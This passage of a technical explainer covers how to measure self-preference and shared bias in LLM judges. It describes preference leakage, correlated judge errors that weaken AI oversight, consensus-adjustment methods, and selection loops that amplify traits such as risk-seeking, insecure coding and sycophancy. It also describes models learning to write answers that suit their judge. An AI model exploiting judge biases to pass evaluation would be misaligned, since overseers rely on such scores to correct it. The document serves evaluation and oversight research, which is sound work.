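The score in the last row is close to zero, which could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama are neutral judges of their students or that both favour the same student equally. The score can't distinguish these cases because, like a remainder, it compares two teachers' verdicts on the same answers. A developer who tested GPT-4o on this pair with Llama as the reference would get a remainder near zero, however strong the models' shared preferences are. Gemini also judged this pair and could have served as an outside reference, but the formula doesn't use its verdicts.

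The leakage weakened as judge and teacher became less closely related. With GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judging in place of the actual teachers, the score for the Mistral students fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it fell to 2.8%, though these are also weaker judges, and a judge that chooses more randomly would have a lower score anyway. The preference persisted when new students were trained on the first students' answers, with scores between 19.3% and 22.3%.

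Li and colleagues also mixed the teachers' answers with other training data. They found that leakage rose with the share of teachers' answers, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

These experiments suggest two ways the choice of reference can skew the remainder. If the model that wrote the rival answers was trained on R's output, R will probably favour the rival, and the remainder will be too large. If R was trained on J's output, R may share J's taste, and the remainder will be too small. The second case is less certain, because the experiments had teachers judge their students but didn't have students judge their teachers.

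### Similar mistakes and predictable text

Two models can also resemble each other without either having trained on the other's answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, and whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

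similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 81.3% of them. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

The experiment used 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers supplied the accuracy and similarity figures. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

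All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so a reference that makes the same mistakes as J will accept many of J's wrong answers, even if it has never seen J's text. The control for accuracy isn't perfect, since a model may be better at free text than at multiple choice, but this is unlikely to produce the same pattern for all nine judges. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable, which would make a suitable reference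 harder to find.

On tasks with no correct answer, judges may share a preference for text they find predictable. This idea comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which used *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena. When users preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, and when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper takes the difference, 0.520, as GPT-4's self-preference. Much of this difference could come from careless votes, because users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. If 5% of votes were mistakes, even a perfect judge would get about 0.36 on this measure.

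The perplexity results are more relevant to the choice of a reference. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, four of the six models tested treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. The perplexity explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexity figures weren't available. *Who Judges Matters* followed up this idea with the regression described earlier, which measures how the estimated family preference changes when each answer's predictability to the judge is included.

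If predictability causes J's bias, a reference will share it whenever J's answers are more predictable to the reference than the rivals' answers, even if the reference has no connection to J.

### Why adding judges may not help

A large panel of references averages out their individual biases only if those biases differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote of 100 people on each pair served as the correct answer.

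The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges provide the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The effective number of votes was similar on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, at 1.99.

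Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 for judges from the same developer to 0.39. The pair with the highest correlation was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of this correlation comes from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli used human disagreement to adjust for difficulty and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, but models may not find the same items difficult as people do. The effective number also reflects errors of every kind, so judges could share many errors on hard items without favouring J, or make mostly different errors and still share a preference for J's style. It gives a developer reason to be cautious about a panel, but the developer can't use it to correct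 a remainder.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with newer judges. Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors by a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

Strong references detect quality but may share J's errors, while the small models share few errors with strong judges but often miss quality, which inflates the remainder. Their errors' low correlation with those of strong judges is also weak evidence of neutrality, because a judge that guesses makes errors that don't correlate with any other judge's, even if it shares J's preferences on the pairs where it isn't guessing.

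The correlation between judges' votes can fall, which looks like an improvement, while their verdicts get worse. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on pairs where judges with strong position bias already supported the losing answer, which made the majority wrong on nearly all of them. With 20% of labels reversed, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

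### Agreement with people

LLM judges can agree with each other about as much as people do while measuring something different from what people measure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

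| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and people were measuring the same thing with different amounts of noise, the last column should be about the geometric mean of the other two. For linguistic acceptability, that mean is 0.356, but the actual figure is 0.207, which is 58% of the mean. The actual figure is 67% of the mean for hallucinations and 83% for task quality, the only criterion with requirements that a rater could verify. The judges therefore share something that people don't, especially on the more subjective criteria.

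Averaging more judges strengthened what they had in common. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people, and the average of all five judges correlated at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an unlimited number of such judges would reach about 0.40, below the 0.43 reached by one additional person. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a person. The extrapolation rests on only five judges, and the gap on hallucinations is very small (0.43 against 0.44). The study found no family preference, so its results concern shared taste more than favour toward particular authors.

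Han and Kim tested whether a second judge can at least confirm which of two systems people prefer. One hypothesis they set in advance was that judges would rank the nine systems in much the same order as the human voters. It failed because the median rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.67, below the required 0.8. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for Luna to 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite.

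They then looked at 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 and were wrong about the same pair, so checking one judge against the other didn't catch the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right about seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of the mistakes, leaving seven correct conclusions out of eight, but it also left 15 pairs without a conclusion. A second judge can therefore help detect an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is reliable, because a developer without human votes can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong.

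On individual answers, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter at once 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. A shared bias could explain the gap, but so could careless votes, which would also make all three judges disagree with the voter. Han and Kim point out that one vote per pair isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The same caution applies to an analysis they cite from the team that runs the Arena, in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges picked the same answer.

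### When agreement becomes the target

Some methods go further and adjust judges' scores to bring them closer together. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare pairs of one another's answers, and used the Elo system, developed for chess, to turn each judge's verdicts into ratings. They then trained a small neural network, without human labels, to adjust the rating updates so that each judge's ratings moved toward the average of all ten.

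The theoretical argument for the method uses a simple model in which each judge's bias moves toward the average bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Zhang and colleagues show that this rule can't increase the total size of the biases, but it also leaves the average bias unchanged. If three judges have biases of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.08 toward the same author, full alignment gives each of them the average, 0.12, and the total stays at 0.36. The total falls only when some judges are biased toward the author and others against it. A judge that started with no bias ends up with the average bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

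On 100 new prompts, the method reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. The simple average of the ten judges' ratings had an even higher correlation, at 0.89. The consensus was therefore a good target on this dataset, but establishing that required human ratings.

Another version of the method, which left out the features that compare each candidate with the judge's own answer, shows why human ratings are needed. The judges' ratings agreed slightly more closely than with the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no adjustment.

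A developer should calculate the remainder from the judges' raw verdicts. If a method has already adjusted J's and R's verdicts toward the same target, the remainder will shrink even if J's bias has not.

### Testing the reference

The first step is to use several references that have no answers of their own in the pool, and to report the remainder for each. An average would hide how much the remainder depends on the choice of reference. In the Flash-Lite example, the four model references gave remainders from +0.03 to +0.27, so a developer could say that Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems more than the other judges did, but not by how much. A narrow range is more informative, although references that share J's bias would also produce one. It helps to include at least one reference whose mistakes differ from J's, since coming from a different developer is weak evidence of independence.

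Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that judges more capable than those on their gold panel might measure self-preference more accurately. Such judges would probably assess quality better, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that they could also share more biases with a strong J, so using the strongest models available does not by itself ensure a neutral reference.

Human labels on a sample of the pools can show whether a reference leans toward J. The direction of R's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose annotators label 100 pairs, each with one answer by J, and R disagrees with them on 16. In those 16, R picks J's answer 12 times and the rival's four times. R therefore picks J's answer eight more times than the annotators do, which suggests a bias of +0.08. Adding this to a remainder of +0.12 gives +0.20, the true bias in the opening example.

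With only 100 labels, this estimate is uncertain. If R had no lean, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. For a 24 to 8 split with 200 labels, the chance is under 1%. Using several annotators per pair reduces the effect of the noisy labels described earlier. Annotators have their own tastes, so on subjective tasks the result shows how R differs from those annotators, which may not be how it differs from the truth.

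A separate test should check whether R can recognise quality. The developer can give both judges pairs of answers from models unrelated to either judge, where one answer is known to be better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution. The differences should be about as subtle as those in the real pools, since a judge that rejects obvious errors may still miss small ones. If J picks the better answer much more often than R does, some of the remainder may reflect J's skill. Adding more judges does not reliably fix a weak reference. In Kohli's RewardBench test, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote of nine judges.

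The developer should also look into where the models came from, including whether R trained on J's answers, whether both trained on a third model's, and whether any rival trained on R's. Companies often don't disclose this, and asking a judge isn't a reliable way to find out. In the study of preference leakage, the three teachers did no better than about chance at recognising their own students' answers. However, a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so training had left detectable traces in the text. A developer could train a similar classifier on answers by J and its rivals, then use it to see whose answers R's most resemble. If R's weights are public, the developer can also check whether J's answers are more predictable to R than the rivals' are. If either check finds no sign of a connection, a shared bias is less likely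 but still possible.

These tests cover only one version of the reference, and hosted models can change or disappear. Gemini 1.5, for example, became unavailable to Li and colleagues before a later experiment. A developer should therefore keep a set of old pools, with both judges' verdicts, and rerun the reference on them regularly and whenever its version changes.

Suppose the old reference had an effect of +0.15 on these pools and the new one has +0.21. J's saved verdicts still give +0.30, so the remainder falls from +0.15 to +0.09. J would seem to have become less biased if the developer compared last year's remainder with this year's. The difference of 0.06 is the part of the change that comes from the reference, at least on prompts like the old ones. If it is larger than the variation between reruns, it is safest to run the new reference on all the earlier pools and recalculate the remainders.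 An open-weight reference avoids most of this work because the developer can keep a copy of the exact model.

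## Repeated selection and training, where the pool changes

Cross-judging requires two judges to assess the same pool. In a training loop, the pool changes every round because the model trains on the judge's picks before writing the next pool.

Suppose a developer runs such a loop twice from the same starting model, once with the tested judge J and once with the reference judge R. In the first round, both judges can choose from the same pool. After that, the loops contain different models, which write different pools. The gap between the final models therefore depends on both how the judges choose and what they choose from.

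### Two judges and two pools

Let P_J be the current pool in J's loop and P_R the current pool in R's loop. Let K_J(P) be the mean of the trait among the answers J keeps from pool P, and K_R(P) the same for R. Then:

K_J(P_J) − K_R(P_R) = [K_J(P_J) − K_R(P_J)] + [K_R(P_J) − K_R(P_R)]

The first bracket is the judge-specific remainder on J's pool. The second bracket is the effect of the pools having diverged, as measured by R's choices.

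For example, suppose the trait is recommending a gamble and half of the answers in the first pool do so. J keeps answers with a mean of 0.65 and R keeps answers with a mean of 0.55, so the remainder is +0.10. If training moves each model to the mean of its kept answers, the second round might look like this:

| | Pool from J's loop | Pool from R's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pool mean | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Mean of J's picks | 0.78 | 0.69 |
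| Mean of R's picks | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The loops now differ by 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. The remainder is +0.08 on J's pool and +0.09 on R's pool, and the rest of the gap comes from the difference between the pools. The 0.18 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of using J instead of R for two rounds, but it is about twice J's extra preference for gambling in either round.

The whole-loop difference can also understate a difference between judges. Suppose J's scores correlate with gambling at 0.4 and R's at 0.2, and each judge keeps two of six answers. In a simple model where every prompt has the same rate of gambling answers, the gap between the two loops' gambling rates is about 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.03 after rounds one to six. J's loop has almost reached 100% gambling after three rounds, and R's loop then catches up. A developer who looked only at the last round would think the judges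 were nearly identical.

### How much the final choice matters

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, measured both parts in a loop that rewrites the programs controlling how a language model uses tools, without changing the model's weights. The model used its tools to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each of 40 rounds, a code-writing model proposed new versions of the programs, and a judge scored the new versions' attempts at 500 shopping tasks without seeing the true rewards.

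Some runs used a judge with a fixed rubric. Others used an "evolved" judge, whose code the researchers had improved on tasks with known rewards and then frozen. Across five runs per judge, all starting from a simple program, the final programs averaged a true reward of 0.6965 with the rubric judge and 0.7797 with the evolved judge.

Teng and colleagues saved the programs and had each judge choose from both collections. Their results give all four combinations:

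| Judge making the final choice | Programs from the rubric judge's loops | Programs from the evolved judge's loops |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge | 0.6965 | 0.7757 |
| Evolved judge | 0.7046 | 0.7797 |

Letting the evolved judge choose from the rubric judge's programs closes only 0.0081 of the 0.0832 gap, or about 9.7%. In the other collection, the two judges' choices differ by 0.0040, or about 5% of the gap. Nearly all of the gap came from which programs the loops had produced.

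Judging may have caused more than 9.7% of the difference, because that figure covers only the last choice. The judge also decided which program to keep throughout the search, and the code-writing model read its scores and written criticisms before proposing new versions. In its own loops, the rubric judge failed to pick the best available program in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds, while the evolved judge would have picked it every time. As Teng and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison doesn't separate the effects of earlier choices, written feedback and chance on the programs.

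The total gap is also uncertain. In a separate series with the same tasks and search settings, runs guided by an evolved judge averaged 0.6984, barely above the rubric judge's result in the main series.

### Saving every pool

The remedy is to save the complete pool, the judge's picks and the model at every round of both loops. J and R then both assess every pool, including those from the other's loop. Only a loop's own judge affects its training, and the other judge's verdicts are used for measurement. Running R on all the pools together at the end is best, since a hosted model can change between rounds.

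The developer should report the remainder for each round, on each loop's pool, separately from the difference between the final models on new prompts. Reporting that difference as J's bias would count the effects of training as part of J's preference.

Saved outputs also let a developer recheck a surprising verdict. *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) describes a system that makes short explainer videos from code and can rewrite its own instructions. In blind comparisons on the training topics, the judge preferred videos made with the rewritten instructions by 11 votes to 1. Lin re-judged the saved videos and found that three judge models picked whichever video came second 62% to 81% of the time. The voting schedule had put the new videos second more often. With the order reversed, the new instructions still won, but the margin was no longer statistically significant.

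A developer can measure how one round of judging changes the model by training two copies of the same saved model, one on J's picks from a pool and the other on R's picks from the same pool. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a similar *swap test* for systems that claim to get better at improving themselves, which applies an earlier and a later improvement procedure to the same starting system with the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, only four made this comparison.

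### A loop that changes a model's values

The experiment with risk-seeking models described at the start tracked a selection loop round by round. Its author fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. He or she measured risk-seeking as the share of answers that took the gamble, and insecure coding as a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's answers about its coding habits were.

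In each round, the judge compared each of six candidates per prompt with an alternative answer and chose two for training the model. The author then measured the value again on prompts not used in training. The experiment varied the judge and the source of the candidates and alternatives.

In each round, *spread* was the standard deviation of the value among the candidates for a prompt, and *agreement* was the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product estimates the selection effect, as in the earlier formula but without the intensity term.

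The experiment tested predictions at three stages:

| Prediction | Result | If one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| The next value equals the mean of the kept answers | Average error 0.081 over 340 rounds | 0.128 |
| Spread × agreement gives the selection effect | R² of 0.80 over 367 rounds | – |
| First-round measurements give the final value of the run | Average error 0.118 | 0.431 |

The second result is the least surprising, because a selection effect depends arithmetically on a correlation and a spread. It mainly shows that the straight-line approximation worked. The third result is more impressive, because spread and agreement from round one, together with the makeup of the pool, were enough to forecast where a run would end. The forecast error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

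The author also added random error to the forecasts where real runs vary, which is in the measurement of the value, the judge's picks and the training. The simulated runs ended with a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 for the real ones. Bands meant to hold 80% of the real final values held 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

Two interventions changed a run's course. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the original, untuned model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. Another run had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale. Replacing its judge with a rule that always kept the least risky answers, which gave an agreement of −1, reversed the run. Each result comes from a single experiment. The second used an extreme rule, so it doesn't show how far an ordinary reference judge would have moved the model.

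Most of the remaining forecast error came from agreement changing during a run. A judge's correlation with the trait can change as the candidates change, even if its weights are fixed. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this drift raised some values and lowered others. So one loop with J and one with R could end with very different values even if J and R were the same judge. A developer needs several runs per judge, and should compare the gap between judges with the variation among runs of the same judge.

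The results cover small models, short loops, two traits and one kind of training, in which the model imitates a few selected answers. They are good evidence that a judge's picks can predict how a model will change. But the published summary describes no test in which a second, fixed judge assessed the same candidates, so we can't tell how many of those picks another judge would have shared.

A trait can also increase when the scoring doesn't measure it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

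Soubki and colleagues tracked this with the Price equation introduced earlier. They weighted each answer by its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the previous one. The covariance between these weights and the trait closely matched the measured change. A developer with saved pools and models can make the same calculation to see whether training favoured the trait more than the judge's picks did.

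### What the loop would do without the judge

Training a model on its own answers can change a trait even if nobody selects among those answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. In each of several cycles, they then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's unselected outputs.

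The traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, meaning a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. Small changes in the setup could change the outcome. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of the trait, but faded when it had trained on 26.

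A loop with no selection is therefore a better baseline than assuming the trait would stay the same. Suppose gambling falls from 0.50 to 0.35 without selection but stays at 0.50 in J's loop. J looks neutral, but its picks have kept the trait 0.15 higher than it would otherwise be. The baseline loop should keep as many answers as J does, chosen at random, because the amount of training data affects the result.

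The training method must match too. Roe and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the main setup, they labelled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model. The labels depended only on which model wrote the answer, so a judge with extreme self-preference would have produced the same labels. Self-preference can therefore amplify a trait that the judge never assessed.

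*Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) used another baseline, which gives every candidate equal weight. A model was trained on its own corrected solutions to mathematics or coding problems, producing three candidate updates. One set of questions was used to select the best candidate and a separate set to score all three. Every candidate, selected or not, then went through another update. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, over 32 runs with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

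| | After one update | After another update |
|---|---|---|
| Selected candidate | +0.016 | −1.760 |
| All candidates weighted equally | −0.686 | −2.059 |
| Difference | +0.70 | +0.30 |

Equal weighting shows that the typical update reduced accuracy. The first update looks harmless among the selected candidates because selection offset the loss. The advantage of selection was smaller after the second update, but the study didn't test whether that decline was due to chance. The study selected candidates by accuracy instead of a judge's opinion, though the same equal-weight baseline works for a judge.

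Dutta and colleagues also tried to separate changes in the model from changes in its training data. They trained both the original model and the updated one on each model's corrections separately. None of these comparisons was conclusive with 16 starting points. A developer could cross J's and R's loops in the same way, but would probably need many more runs.

### Lucky winners

If a loop keeps whatever scores highest, some of the winners will have been lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with a version of the breeder's equation. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e the standard deviation of the part of the scoring error that differs between candidates. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is then:

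h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose four candidates have a true spread of 2 points and a scoring error of 8. The best-scoring one will score about 8.5 points above average, but h² is 4/68, or about 0.06, so its expected real advantage is only 0.5 points. Scoring on 16 times as many items reduces the error to 2 points. The winner then scores about 2.9 points above average, and half of that advantage is real.

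Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better. When the loops reused the same 16 items for selection, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, they were 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain. It also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a small improvement.

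This affects cross-judging when the trait is quality as scored by one of the judges. J's scores for its own picks include the lucky errors that got those answers picked, while R's scores for the same answers don't. J will therefore seem to prefer its picks more strongly than R does, even if the judges have identical preferences. Rerunning J on the saved answers removes the luck that comes from J's inconsistency, but removing the luck that comes from the choice of prompts requires new prompts.

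Measurement error can also make a model appear to change when nobody has trained it. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on competition mathematics, with 128 attempts per problem. In the second evaluation, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first. Requiring at least two correct attempts reduced the false gains to zero in that comparison, but across 110 comparisons of the same untrained model, the rate of false gains was 5.8%. A loop should include several evaluations of a frozen model, because a single evaluation may underestimate the noise.

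### When to freeze the judge

R should stay frozen throughout. J should stay frozen too if the developer wants to know how changing pools affect a given judge, because otherwise a change in J's selection effect could come from J or from the pool.

If the developer plans to use the current model as the judge in every round, an experiment that freezes J would test a different loop. It could also hide a growing self-preference. As the model's style moves away from the original's, the frozen judge may favour the new model's answers less, while the updated judge continues to favour them because they resemble its own.

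Saved versions of the judge solve this. Call the original judge J0 and the version after three rounds J3, with pools P0 and P3. Suppose J0 has a selection effect of +0.15 on P0 and J3 has an effect of +0.20 on P3. The preference seems to have risen slightly. If J0 has an effect of only +0.05 on P3, the change splits as follows:

0.20 − 0.15 = (0.20 − 0.05) + (0.05 − 0.15) = 0.15 − 0.10

The judge's preference rose by 0.15 on the current pool, and the change of pool lowered the original judge's effect by 0.10. To check whether the rise is self-preference, the developer can have J0 and J3 assess similar answers from another model. If J3's preference has risen just as much for those answers, the rise more likely reflects a change in general taste.

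There are good reasons to let a judge change during training. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue that a frozen judge limits progress, because training stops helping once the answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. Their method updates the judge on pairs of answers whose order is known from how the model produced them. For example, it treats an answer assembled from solved subtasks as better than one written in a single attempt. The method kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods declined after two.

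Chu and colleagues avoid training the judge on its own verdicts because that could reinforce its biases. The pairs they train it on instead reduce this risk but could teach the judge a new preference, such as one for answers that look assembled from parts. A frozen reference model would help detect that change.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same. In such a case, the developer can run the original judge on the later answers. If it also accepts more of them than it did of the early answers, the model has learned to write answers that suit the original judge. If only the updated judge accepts more, the judge has become more lenient, at least toward that model's answers.
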